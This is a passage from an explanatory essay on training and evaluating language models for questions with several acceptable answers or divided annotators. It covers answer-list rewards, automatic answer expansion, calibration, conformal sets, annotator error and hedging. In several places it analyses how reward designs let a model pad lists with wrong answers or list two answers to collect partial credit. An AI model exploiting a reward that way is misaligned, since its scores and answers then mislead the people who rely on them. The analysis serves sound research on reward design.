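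The other design rewards the model for listing every acceptable answer in one response. Suppose A and B are the only acceptable answers, and the reward is the share of them that the response names. Then "A" earns 0.5 and "A or B" earns 1. The highest-scoring response names both, so a reader who asks only once sees both.

### Rewarding a list of fixed length

In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) call their version of the second design Multi-Answer RL. The model reasons once and then lists exactly K different answers, and its reward is the number that are in the acceptable-answer set. If K is 2, listing A and B on the 60/40 item gives a reward of 2, while listing A and C gives 1. A list that repeats an answer gets no reward.

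A second version extends RLCR, which scores one answer and its confidence, to a confidence for each answer in the list:

reward = number correct − average of (qᵢ − correctᵢ)²

Here qᵢ is the confidence in answer i, and correctᵢ is 1 if that answer is acceptable and 0 otherwise. On the 60/40 item with K = 2, the best confidences depend on what the developers recorded.

| Response | A and B both accepted | One sampled key | Majority key |
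|---|---|---|---|
| A at 100%, B at 100% | 2.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| A at 60%, B at 40% | 1.74 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| A at 100%, B at 0% | 1.50 | 0.60 | 1.00 |

If the data accepts both answers, the model scores best by giving each 100% confidence, which shows that both are acceptable but doesn't show the 60/40 split. With sampled keys, the best response lists both answers with their true shares. With a majority key, the best response again omits the split, as in single-answer RLCR.

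Puri and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to list three answers to each problem in three datasets. DDXPlus pairs descriptions of patients with lists of plausible diagnoses, HotpotQA was used with one or both relevant paragraphs missing, and MBPP contains short programming tasks that many programs can solve. For comparison, they trained the same model with an ordinary right-or-wrong reward and sampled three separate responses. The table shows the versions without confidences. Length is in tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes.

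| Dataset | Training | Coverage score | Top-answer accuracy | Length for three answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDXPlus | Single answer | 0.62 | 0.50 | 1,191 |
| DDXPlus | List | 0.79 | 0.42 | 677 |
| HotpotQA, paragraphs missing | Single answer | 0.17 | 0.19 | 1,466 |
| HotpotQA, paragraphs missing | List | 0.27 | 0.19 | 544 |
| MBPP | Single answer | 0.98 | 0.29 | 512 |
| MBPP | List | 1.35 | 0.49 | 235 |

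Training on lists raised the coverage score on all three datasets and shortened the output, because the model reasoned once instead of three times. On DDXPlus, top-answer accuracy fell from 0.50 to 0.42. The list format may have caused the drop, because the single-answer model's accuracy also fell to 0.42 when it was prompted to list three diagnoses. That prompt raised its coverage only to 0.67, so most of the coverage gain came from training.

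The paper's formula defines the coverage score as the share of listed answers that are correct, but on the two datasets other than DDXPlus, the figures look like the average number correct per list. On DDXPlus, a share of 0.79 is hard to reconcile with a top-answer accuracy of 0.42, because the second and third diagnoses would have to be right about 97% of the time. Coverage and top-answer accuracy probably use different standards of correctness, so the gain in one cannot be compared directly with the loss in the other.

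Neither reading of the score measures what share of the acceptable answers the model found. One patient in DDXPlus has nine accepted diagnoses, so a list of three can name at most a third of them. The model trained with confidences gave this patient pulmonary embolism at 45%, pneumonia at 35% and tuberculosis at 20%. Only pneumonia and tuberculosis are among the nine. The reward for this list is 2 − 0.42, or about 1.58.

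### Padding

A fixed list length also lets the model add wrong answers without penalty. If K is 3, the model has to add a third answer to A and B on the 60/40 item, and "A, B, C" still earns the full 2 points. On a question with one right answer, every list of three must contain two wrong ones. When Puri and colleagues varied the length on DDXPlus, the coverage score fell from 0.78 for lists of two to 0.62 for lists of five, even though longer lists contained more correct diagnoses in total.

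In the version with confidences, the model can put 0% on an answer it added only to fill the list, but it didn't learn to do this well. On the HotpotQA questions, the right answer was among its three answers less than 30% of the time, but the stated confidences still tended to add up to 100%. ECE for the top answer was 0.31, compared with 0.13 for the model trained with single-answer RLCR.

A list may also repeat an answer in different forms. Two MBPP programs count as different if their syntax differs. In one published example, the first and third programs both convert two numbers to text and compare the lengths, but the third just stores the text in variables first.

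### Finding the other answers automatically

Most question sets record one answer per question, so a reward for lists first needs the missing alternatives. Zhang, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *A2SEARCH*, find them without human annotators. Their system, A²Search, works in four steps:

1. Five models that can search Wikipedia each answer every question 16 times.
2. A language model removes answers that mean the same as the recorded one. The system also discards all of a model's answers to a question if none matches the recorded answer, since that model probably cannot solve it.
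3. Four other models read the search results behind each remaining answer and judge whether they support it. An answer stays if at least three of the four say so.
4. A language model merges different wordings of the same answer.

This method found alternative answers for 19% of 49,938 questions. The rate was highest, at 27.6%, for MuSiQue, a set of questions that require several steps of reasoning. Two of the researchers checked 100 accepted alternatives and agreed with 96. When alternatives needed only one vote instead of three, the two researchers agreed with 64.

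Many of these alternatives come from loosely worded questions. One question asks where Hayranidil Kadın's husband died. The recorded answer is Constantinople, and the alternative is Çırağan Palace, which is in Constantinople. Searching for evidence works in such cases, but a Wikipedia page is unlikely to settle whether "not toxic" is an acceptable label for a borderline comment.

The search can also miss a minority answer, because an alternative enters the set only if one of the five models produces it. All five had trained on questions with single answers, which can make other answers rare. If each model gives B once in a thousand attempts, 80 attempts have about an 8% chance of producing it. Checking 100 accepted answers does not measure these omissions.

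A²Search then trains a model with GRPO on the expanded answer sets. The reward uses *precision*, the share of listed answers that are accepted, and *recall*, the share of accepted answers that the model lists. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). If at least one listed answer is accepted,

reward = 0.6 + 0.4 × F1

A valid response with no accepted answer earns 0.1, and a badly formatted one earns 0. The model chooses how many answers to give.

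| Response | A and B both accepted | Only A accepted |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| A, B | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| A, B, C | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Padding now lowers the reward, but not by much. Suppose only one answer is accepted, and the model thinks it is A with probability c and B otherwise. Answering A earns c + 0.1(1 − c) on average, while listing both earns 0.87 for certain. The model earns more by listing both unless it is more than about 85% sure of A. A list of two answers may therefore mean that both are acceptable, or only that the model doesn't know which one is right.

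On four sets of multi-step questions, the A²Search model with 7 billion parameters had an average F1 of 48.4%, compared with 44.4% for the same training with only the recorded answers. For models with 3 billion parameters, the scores were 43.1% and 35.8%. These tests record one answer per question and give partial credit for a list of two answers if either one matches, so part of the gain may come from guessing twice.

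AmbigQA is a better test, because human annotators recorded an average of 2.1 answers to each question. Without training on AmbigQA, the larger A²Search model scored 48.1%, compared with 44.6% for the single-answer version. It still listed too few answers, averaging 1.45 per question. On MuSiQue, it gave more than one answer to 47% of the test questions, while Zhang and colleagues verified alternatives for only 19.7%. Their verification is strict, so some of the extra answers may be valid.

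### Listing readings only when a question is unclear

Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, ask the model to also give the reading of the question behind each answer. It writes up to five pairs of readings and answers. For example, one question about a passage on the history of Silesia is "What other state ruled it?" This could mean the state before Bohemia (Greater Moravia), the state after Bohemia (the early Polish state) or the ruler in the 14th century (the Holy Roman Empire).

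The reward depends on how many answers the data records for a question. If it records several, the reward is recall, so naming two of three recorded answers earns 2/3. If it records only one, the reward is precision, so giving the right answer plus one wrong alternative earns 1/2. The data needs to contain only answers, and the model learns to write the interpretations of the question without being scored on them.

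During training, the model has to judge whether a question is ambiguous or clear. Suppose the data records both A and B as answers with probability r, and only A otherwise. Listing both earns r + (1 − r)/2 on average, and answering only A earns r/2 + (1 − r), so listing both is better when r is above one half. In the original training data for Abg-CoQA, a set of questions about passages, only about 11% of questions were ambiguous. Saparina and Lapata repeated the ambiguous questions until they outnumbered the clear ones by three to one. If the model cannot tell the two kinds apart, this change alone makes listing both the better choice.

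The results match this calculation. The table compares four ways of using Qwen3 4B on Abg-CoQA and on Ambrosia, where the task is to turn questions into database queries. In each pair, the first figure is the percentage of ambiguous questions for which the model found every recorded answer, and the second is the precision on clear questions.

| Method | Abg-CoQA | Ambrosia |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting only | 45.5 / 40.6 | 3.8 / 18.8 |
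| Supervised fine-tuning | 20.3 / 70.6 | 58.8 / 74.7 |
| Recall and precision rewards | 61.0 / 40.7 | 74.1 / 74.7 |
| Same rewards, original mix of questions | 15.5 / 82.1 | 9.2 / 81.7 |

Training with the two rewards produced the most complete sets of answers on both tests. But on Abg-CoQA, more than half of the answers the model listed for clear questions were spurious, and clear questions make up 88% of that test. When trained on the original mix of questions, the model mostly went back to giving one answer. How readily it lists alternatives therefore depends heavily on how often ambiguous questions appear in training. The recall reward also doesn't discourage the model from padding its list of answers to ambiguous questions, up to the limit of five.

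When prompted to list readings, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both since superseded, found every answer to only 16.0% and 14.5% of Ambrosia's ambiguous questions, respectively. They had not trained on Ambrosia, so they had no practice with its conventions for writing queries. The trained model found every answer to 49.1% of the questions in AmbiQT, a different set of database questions that it had not trained on either. On the same set, a prompted Qwen model with 235 billion parameters found every answer to 38.2% of the questions, and a model trained with supervised fine-tuning did so for 9.1%.

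The readings also explain disagreement that arises because people understood the question differently. Three annotators examined 30 ambiguous questions from each main dataset and judged that about 90% of the readings fitted the answers they were paired with. The readings do not help when two annotators understand a comment the same way but disagree about whether it is toxic.

### Several right answers can look like doubt

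Accepting several answers also makes confidence harder to measure. Many methods measure it by asking a model the same question repeatedly and checking how often its answers agree. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model asked to name a headache drug that needs no prescription. In 20 tries, the model answers acetaminophen six times, ibuprofen twelve times and something wrong twice. It is right 90% of the time, but its measured confidence in acetaminophen is only 30%.

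MACE, a benchmark built to study this, has 12,000 factual questions in six subjects. Each question asks for one example of something, such as a person who won a given award in a given period, and has one, two, four or six correct answers. The figures below are percentages for LLaMA-3.1-70B, an open-weight model.

| Correct answers per question | Accuracy | Agreement among repeated answers | Stated confidence |
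|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.0 | 51.3 | 94.8 |
| 2 | 55.4 | 48.9 | 94.7 |
| 4 | 59.9 | 40.2 | 93.1 |
| 6 | 61.7 | 35.9 | 92.3 |

As the number of correct answers rose, the model became more accurate, but its repeated answers to the same question matched less often. Confidence measured by this agreement was slightly too high on questions with one correct answer and 26 percentage points too low on questions with six. A single answer key encourages overconfidence instead. Most of the study's 15 confidence estimates also fell, but only seven ended below the model's accuracy. The confidence the model stated fell slightly and stayed far too high.

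Larger models were more affected, probably because they can give more of the correct answers and alternate among them. As the number of correct answers rose from one to six, agreement fell by 15 points for the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA model and by 6 points for the 8-billion-parameter one.

Wang and colleagues propose adding up the probabilities of all the sampled answers instead of looking only at the most common one. On the full mixture of questions, their method gave a right answer higher confidence than a wrong one 76.7% of the time, compared with 75.3% for agreement and 50% for chance.

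Adding up the probabilities works when a model that lacks the answer spreads its guesses thinly over many possibilities. It would not work on the 60/40 item, because A and B are the only options and their probabilities always add up to 100%. One variant in the study rescales the probabilities to add up to 100% on every question, and it scored exactly 50%. MACE questions also differ from contested ones because someone who answers "ibuprofen" need not think "acetaminophen" is wrong.

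### Sets with a guaranteed coverage

*Conformal prediction* builds a set of answers from a trained model's probabilities, without further training. The user chooses the share of cases, 1 − α, in which the set should contain the keyed answer. The method then records the probability that the model gave to the keyed answer for each of n held-out items. In a standard version, the threshold is the ⌊α(n + 1)⌋-th smallest of these probabilities, where the brackets mean rounding down. For a new item, the set contains every answer whose probability reaches the threshold. If the new item comes from the same population as the held-out ones, the set contains its keyed answer with probability at least 1 − α, however poor the model is.

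The guarantee applies only to the kind of key used to set the threshold. Suppose there are 99 held-out items like the 60/40 item, the model gives A 60% and B 40% on each, and the target is 90%. The threshold is then the tenth smallest recorded probability. With majority keys, every recorded probability is 60%, so the threshold is 60% and the set contains only A. This set always includes the majority answer, but it includes a random annotator's answer only 60% of the time. With sampled keys, about 40 of the recorded probabilities are 40%, so the threshold drops to 40% and the set contains both answers.

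*Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth* (Stutz, Roy and colleagues, 2023) reports the same problem in dermatology. Several dermatologists ranked the plausible diagnoses for each of 1,949 cases, which covered 419 skin conditions, and the researchers turned these rankings into a weight for each condition. When they set the threshold using the top-weighted condition as the answer key and aimed for 73% coverage, the sets contained on average only 62% of the weight. Some sets left out conditions that the experts considered highly plausible.

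Their correction draws ten labels for each held-out case, in proportion to the experts' weights, and calculates the threshold from all of them. This raised coverage of expert opinion to the 73% target, but the average set grew from 2.66 conditions to 4.57. The smaller sets had left out some of the experts' disagreement, so a doctor using the larger ones would have more conditions to consider.

Drawing several labels per case weakens the formal guarantee, since the labels for one case are not independent examples. Stutz and colleagues prove coverage of only 1 − 2α, which is 46% here, although observed coverage was close to the target. Drawing one label per case keeps the full guarantee, but the result varies more from draw to draw. *E-Values Expand the Scope of Conformal Prediction* (2025) proves the full guarantee for several labels per case using a different statistical measure of evidence.

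Even the full guarantee holds only on average across cases, so sets could reach 73% by containing nearly all expert opinion on easy cases and much less on disputed ones. The sets also depend on the model's probabilities. If reward training has lowered B's probability to 0.1%, a threshold low enough to include B will also include every other answer with a probability of at least 0.1%.

### What a set leaves out

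A set of acceptable answers doesn't show how much support each one has. If both answers qualify, the response is "A or B" whether people split 60/40 or 95/5. A reader could easily conclude that opinion is evenly divided, and if the reward only counts accepted answers, the model earns no extra reward for correcting that impression.

The set also does not show why people differ. Two diagnoses might appear together because the photograph is unclear, because dermatologists apply different criteria, or because the model has seen too few similar cases. Of the methods here, only Saparina and Lapata's attaches a reason to each answer, and those reasons cover only differences in how people read the question.

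## When should a model hedge, and when should it give a verdict?

Soft labels, sampled keys and answer sets all preserve disagreement, but only some of it is informative. An annotator who misread the question adds as much to the 40% for B as one who thought it over and chose B. How a model should answer depends on why people disagreed, which vote shares do not record.

### Why annotators disagree

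*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of disagreement about whether a chatbot's output is safe. Some annotators misunderstand the task or carry it out badly, which calls for better training and quality control. Some guidelines are ambiguous and need rewriting. Annotators may also hold different values, which calls for deliberation about whose views to include.

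Ambiguous questions and incomplete evidence are two other sources that matter outside safety labeling. *From Answers to Interpretations* (Nahum, Nayman and colleagues, 2026) recommends asking for clarification or abstaining when the question is ambiguous, and hedging or using tools when the model lacks knowledge. The table extends this advice to all five sources.

| Source | Example | What to do with the labels | What the model should say |
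|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator error | Someone rates the user's message instead of the chatbot's reply | Correct or discard them | The verdict, without a hedge |
| Unclear instructions | The guidelines don't say whether changing the subject is a safe reply | Clarify the rule and relabel | The verdict, with the rule it applies |
| Ambiguous wording | "When did The Office end?" could mean the British or the American series | Record an answer for each reading | A question, or an answer that states its reading |
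| Missing evidence | A photograph is too blurred for a firm diagnosis | Keep the uncertainty or get more evidence | A probability, and what would settle the matter |
| Differing values | People disagree about whether a joke is offensive | Keep the votes and a record of who cast them | The main positions, and a verdict only under a named standard |

Oesterling and colleagues looked for these sources in DICES-350, a set of 350 chatbot conversations that 123 people each rated for safety. For each person, they trained a small model to predict that person's ratings from readable rules, such as "unsafe if the text contains a false claim and the chatbot changes the subject". They then compared these rules with those learned from safety experts' labels.

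Some annotators mistakenly rated a conversation unsafe because the user wrote something harmful, even though the task was to judge the chatbot's reply. Others objected when the chatbot deflected a harmful remark instead of rejecting it, or when it asked a friendly follow-up question about a harmful topic. The experts called such replies safe, but the guidelines did not clearly cover them.

The researchers also trained models on the majority ratings of demographic groups. In one conversation, a user claimed that the Earth is flat, and the chatbot responded kindly before changing the subject to Mount Everest. Millennial annotators tended to call this unsafe, while older annotators were more likely to accept it. Most groups had rules that identified conversations they considered unsafe but the overall majority considered safe, and an answer key based on the overall majority would leave out those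 objections.

The method's rules can only mark a conversation as unsafe, so they cannot represent a group that accepts something the majority condemns. Oesterling and colleagues suggest adding minority groups' rules to the majority's, but this would only let those groups condemn more replies, not clear any that another group condemns. The rules are also approximate. When language models served as the annotators, the rules reproduced 71% to 83% of their labels.

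Unclear instructions and differing values are hard to separate in practice. For example, a developer who rewrites the guidelines to say that deflection is unsafe makes them clearer, but also takes a side in a disagreement about values.

### Separating errors from legitimate variation

Asking annotators to review their own work is a more direct way to find errors. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) had four annotators give one or more labels to each of 500 natural language inference items from ChaosNLI, with a one-sentence explanation for each label. At least a month later, the same annotators judged whether each explanation made sense for its label, without being told who had written it. A label counts as an error if the people who gave it reject all their own explanations for it.

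Of the 878 distinct labels on the 500 items, 129 were errors by this definition. Removing them lowered the average number of labels per item from 1.76 to 1.50, so most of the variation survived. The pattern seems similar in *HelpSteer2* and another dataset of human preferences between chatbot responses. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites a finding that more than 30% of the examples in these two datasets contain disagreement, and that pure error explains less than a quarter of those cases.

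One VariErr item shows how a raw split between annotators can mislead. In the context, newspaper preprints might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents each, and the statement is that they can cost as much as $5. One annotator chose entailment, two chose neutral and one chose contradiction. On review, the annotators who had chosen entailment and contradiction withdrew those labels, which left only neutral. A soft label of 25/50/25 would have taught a model to report a disagreement that the annotators no longer had.

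Even so, two of the other three annotators accepted the explanation for the contradiction label that its own author had rejected, so whether a label is an error can depend on who reviews it.

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, used the same data to test whether annotators were aiming at one shared truth or at several personal ones. They measured how much acceptance of an explanation varied with the item, the explanation's author, the judge, and the pairing of author and judge. They concluded that personal truths describe the data better.

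The numbers support this only weakly. If truths are personal, author and pairing effects should far exceed the item effect by the paper's formula. The variances were 0.02 for authors and 0.23 for pairings, compared with 0.94 for items. The largest variance, 1.16, was for judges, possibly only because some of the four were stricter than others. Chew and colleagues also concede that stable patterns of agreement could come from shared shortcuts or differences in expertise.

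Vote shares cannot settle such questions because different patterns of judgment can produce the same shares. Suppose four annotators may each choose several emotions for a passage. If two choose both sadness and fear and two choose neither, each emotion has a share of 50%, just as it would if two chose only sadness and two chose only fear. *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (Öhman, Koufakou and Diegoli, 2026) found that missing answers can also look like disagreement. Of three annotators working on 1,677 passages from Hemingway's *The Old Man and the Sea*, two gave an emotion for 1,593 and 1,369 passages, but the third for only 184. A program that reads the blanks as "no emotion" would count disagreements where one person had not answered.

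### The case against annotator shares

Singh and colleagues start from the opposing premise that, on data with genuine epistemic uncertainty, the annotation distribution "is the ground truth". But epistemic uncertainty means missing knowledge. If annotators lack that knowledge, the distribution of their votes accurately describes what they say but is a poor guide to the answer.

*Express Your Doubts* (2025) disagrees with Baan and colleagues, who define calibration as matching the share of annotators who chose each answer. If annotators are usually right and their mistakes are independent, a 60% share for answer A in a large panel greatly understates the chance that A is true.

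Singer, Arab and colleagues (2026), in *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators*, treated the share of votes for each answer as its probability of being correct and compared it with reference labels on 39 human-labeled datasets. The shares were underconfident here too, with an average ECE of 12.0%. They also prove that, under fairly general conditions, the vote shares of a growing panel become calibrated only if its members are right nearly all the time. If each annotator is right 60% of the time, the share voting for the correct answer stays near 60% as the panel grows, while the majority answer becomes almost certain to be correct.

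More elaborate methods were overconfident instead. Dawid–Skene, a 1979 method that estimates each annotator's error rates along with the true labels, had an average ECE of 13.6%, perhaps because annotators' mistakes are less independent than it assumes. Temperature scaling on items with known answers reduced this to 5.9%, but reduced the ECE of the vote shares only to 10.6%. Developers who have some trustworthy answers to calibrate against can therefore estimate the probability that a factual label is true more accurately than by counting votes. But some of the 39 datasets concern toxicity, where there may not be one true label.

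A crowd can also be confidently wrong. If three annotators each have a probability p of being right, their majority is right with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

which is 78% when p is 0.7 but only 35% when p is 0.4. With 101 annotators and p at 0.4, it falls to about 2%. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) studied a shared bias that arises when the thing annotators are looking for is rare or common. Groups usually made fewer errors than individuals, but in two cases they made more. A 60/40 split is thus compatible with A being almost certainly true, with B being almost certainly true, and with there being no truth to find. Laypeople who split 60/40 on a medical question have not given the answer a 60% chance of being right.

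The shares also depend on who was asked. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), a study of sexism detection in Arabic, notes that annotators' beliefs and identities can shape what they find offensive. Even the four VariErr annotators used the three labels in different proportions, according to *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026). Suppose 80% of one group and 30% of another would answer A. The share of A is 60% on a panel drawn 60% from the first group, but 45% on a panel drawn 30% from that group.

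### Does a majority key avoid these problems?

In the last example, changing the panel moves A's share by 15 percentage points, but it changes the majority key from A to B. If the crowd shares a mistake, the majority key contains it too, as if it were settled. Someone who has the votes and a record of who cast them can reweight the groups or give experts more influence, but the key alone doesn't even show that the result was close.

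This reply fails when errors are scattered, because a majority vote removes them but vote shares preserve them. Suppose that everyone who pays attention to an item answers A, but a tenth of annotators choose between A and B at random. The majority key is A, which is right, but the soft label gives B 5% even though nobody doubts that the answer is A. Developers who keep the votes therefore have a reason to check them for errors, as Weber-Genzel and colleagues did, before using them as a training target.

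The objections apply only to treating shares as probabilities of truth, so developers can still record the shares. For factual questions, a developer can use the votes as evidence to estimate how likely each answer is to be true. For questions of value, the share is informative if the model presents it as a share and says whose opinions it describes.

### When a 60/40 split justifies a verdict

Someone who has to make a decision needs more than a report of how opinion is split. A moderator has to remove a comment or leave it up, and a doctor has to treat a patient or wait. If a model writes "people disagree about this" under every comment, the moderator can't use its answers to choose which comments to remove.

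Suppose that answer A means a comment breaks a forum's rules, and that the probability of this is 60%. Removing the comment is a mistake if B is right, and keeping it is a mistake if A is right. If p is the probability of A, removal has the lower expected cost when

p > cost of wrongly removing / (cost of wrongly removing + cost of wrongly keeping)

At 60%, the moderator should remove the comment unless wrongly removing it is more than 1.5 times as bad as wrongly keeping it. The table adds a third option, a careful review that always finds the right answer but has a loss of 5.

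| Cost of wrongly removing | Cost of wrongly keeping | Expected cost of removing | Expected cost of keeping | Best choice without review | Best choice with review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 4 | 6 | Remove | Remove |
| 20 | 10 | 8 | 6 | Keep | Review |
| 10 | 50 | 4 | 30 | Remove | Remove |

A 60/40 split can therefore justify acting on A at once, without paying for a second opinion. But the right action depends on the consequences of each option, which differ between forums and may be unavailable to the model. The forum in the second row should keep or review a comment that has a 60% probability of breaking the rules, but remove one at 95%. If the model outputs only "breaks the rules", the forum can't tell these cases apart. A model that reports the probability lets each forum weigh the consequences itself. The announced confidence thresholds of Kalai and colleagues use the same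 arithmetic, but the model must be given the threshold before it answers.

The calculation requires the probability that A is right, which may be far from A's share of the votes. In a dispute about values, a 60% vote share may not be a probability of being right. The same calculation could then be used to weigh the 40% who would object to removing the comment against the 60% who would object to keeping it. That treats every objection as equally important, which is a political choice that someone should make openly.

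### Abstaining, stating a probability or describing the dispute

On the 60/40 item, a model could decline to answer, say "A, 60%", or explain that most people would choose A but a large minority would choose B, and why.

*Crowd-Calibrator* (Khurana, Nalisnick and colleagues, 2024) tested abstention on subjective items. It uses one model to predict the majority answer and another to estimate how a crowd would vote, and it abstains if the two distributions are too far apart. On the 60/40 item, a model that gives A 99% is 0.39 away from the crowd, so the system would probably abstain. If the model gives A 60%, it matches the crowd exactly, and the system could answer even though the crowd is divided. Some versions therefore add the entropy of the model's own probabilities to the distance, so that they also abstain when both distributions are close to even.

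The researchers compared Crowd-Calibrator with a simpler system that abstains whenever the model's confidence is low. On 312 ChaosNLI items, the simpler system could reach 90% accuracy only by answering just 8% of them, while one version of Crowd-Calibrator reached the same accuracy answering 36%. On hate speech, the two were about level, at 69% and 70%. The gap probably shrank because the hate speech items had at most five votes each, compared with 100 in ChaosNLI, so the researchers had to estimate the crowd's views from models of 24 individual annotators. On three other hate speech datasets, however, Crowd-Calibrator did better than the simpler system.

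Abstaining makes sense when someone else is better placed to answer, as a specialist may be with a blurred photograph. But a human moderator judging a joke that divides people is just one more annotator, so passing the question on only changes whose values decide it. Abstaining also withholds how people are split, which the moderator might have found useful.

A probability is short, and other software can use it directly, but "60%" could mean either a share of people or the chance that the answer is right. A written description can make the meaning clear and also include a verdict: "Most people would find this insulting, though many would read it as banter; under this forum's rules it should be removed." A description takes longer to read, though, and can mislead if the model invents the reasons it gives.

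To choose the right response, a model must recognize why an answer is uncertain, and current methods do this poorly. Nahum and colleagues had a model list possible clarifications of a question, grouped those with the same meaning, and measured how widely the clarifications were spread across the groups. Across three benchmarks, this measure separated ambiguous questions from clear ones with a score of 63.3, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. Methods that also compared the model's answers scored 60.9 at best. The study leaves out fully specified questions with several valid answers, which would include most disputes about values.

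### How readers respond to hedges

A hedge is useful only if readers act on it. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) showed people difficult geography questions with the opening words of a model's reply, such as "I think it's...". Participants chose whether to rely on the reply or look up the answer themselves. They never saw the model's answer, so only the wording could influence them. The study had 45 bilingual participants for each of French, German and Japanese, all of whom also did the task in English.

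Participants relied on emphatic replies 66% of the time in English, 55% in French, 62% in German and 79% in Japanese. They relied less on replies that expressed uncertainty, so hedges change behavior. But people rely on plain answers, which contain no marker of confidence, even more than on emphatic ones. Readers treat the absence of a hedge as a reason for trust, and most of the wrong answers that Sadi and colleagues collected were plain statements.

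Participants were more willing to rely on a hedged reply in Japanese than in English. Japanese speakers hedge more in ordinary conversation, and GPT-4o's replies showed the same pattern. When prompted to express its confidence, it used weak wording such as "I think" in 59% of its Japanese replies but only about 4% of its English ones. This fits the worry that readers learn to ignore hedges that appear everywhere, although here the habit comes from the language rather than from experience with one model.

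The experiment used factual questions that participants could look up, so it does not show how readers respond to "people disagree about this" when no search would settle the question. Some might take the phrase as a reason to think harder, and others as permission to keep the view they already had.

### Training hedges to match the model's own uncertainty

In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to choose hedges that match how consistently they answer. They sampled ten responses to each of 5,654 factual questions and, for each response, measured the share of the others that did not contradict it. They then added a phrase that people associate with that share. An answer consistent with 55% to 70% of the samples gets "likely", one with 30% to 40% gets "somewhat doubtful", and one with more than 90% gets "certain".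 They then trained the model on its own hedged responses.

On the scale used to score the match between wording and consistency, 0.5 means the two are unrelated and 1 means they agree perfectly. OLMo 2, a 13-billion-parameter model, scored 0.52 before training and 0.58 when prompted to express uncertainty. After training it scored 0.78, and it did almost as well on two sets of questions it had not trained on. Accuracy fell by 0.5 to 3.6 percentage points. Training can therefore make hedges much more informative about a model's consistency with a small loss of accuracy.

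The trained model's replies are not always helpful. When asked who directed *Two of Us*, it answered that it was "unlikely" to be Bryan Elsley. This may accurately describe the model's state, but "I don't know" would be more useful to a reader who wanted a name.

The method also teaches the model to describe the spread of its own answers, whatever that spread is. If a model answers A 60% of the time on the running item, it learns to call A "likely" and B "somewhat doubtful". If reward training on a majority key has already pushed it to 99.9% for A, it learns to call A "certain", which accurately describes the model's answers but hides the dispute. A developer could instead base the phrase on the share of annotators who chose each answer, and word it to make clear that it describes opinion, but Eikema and colleagues did not test this.
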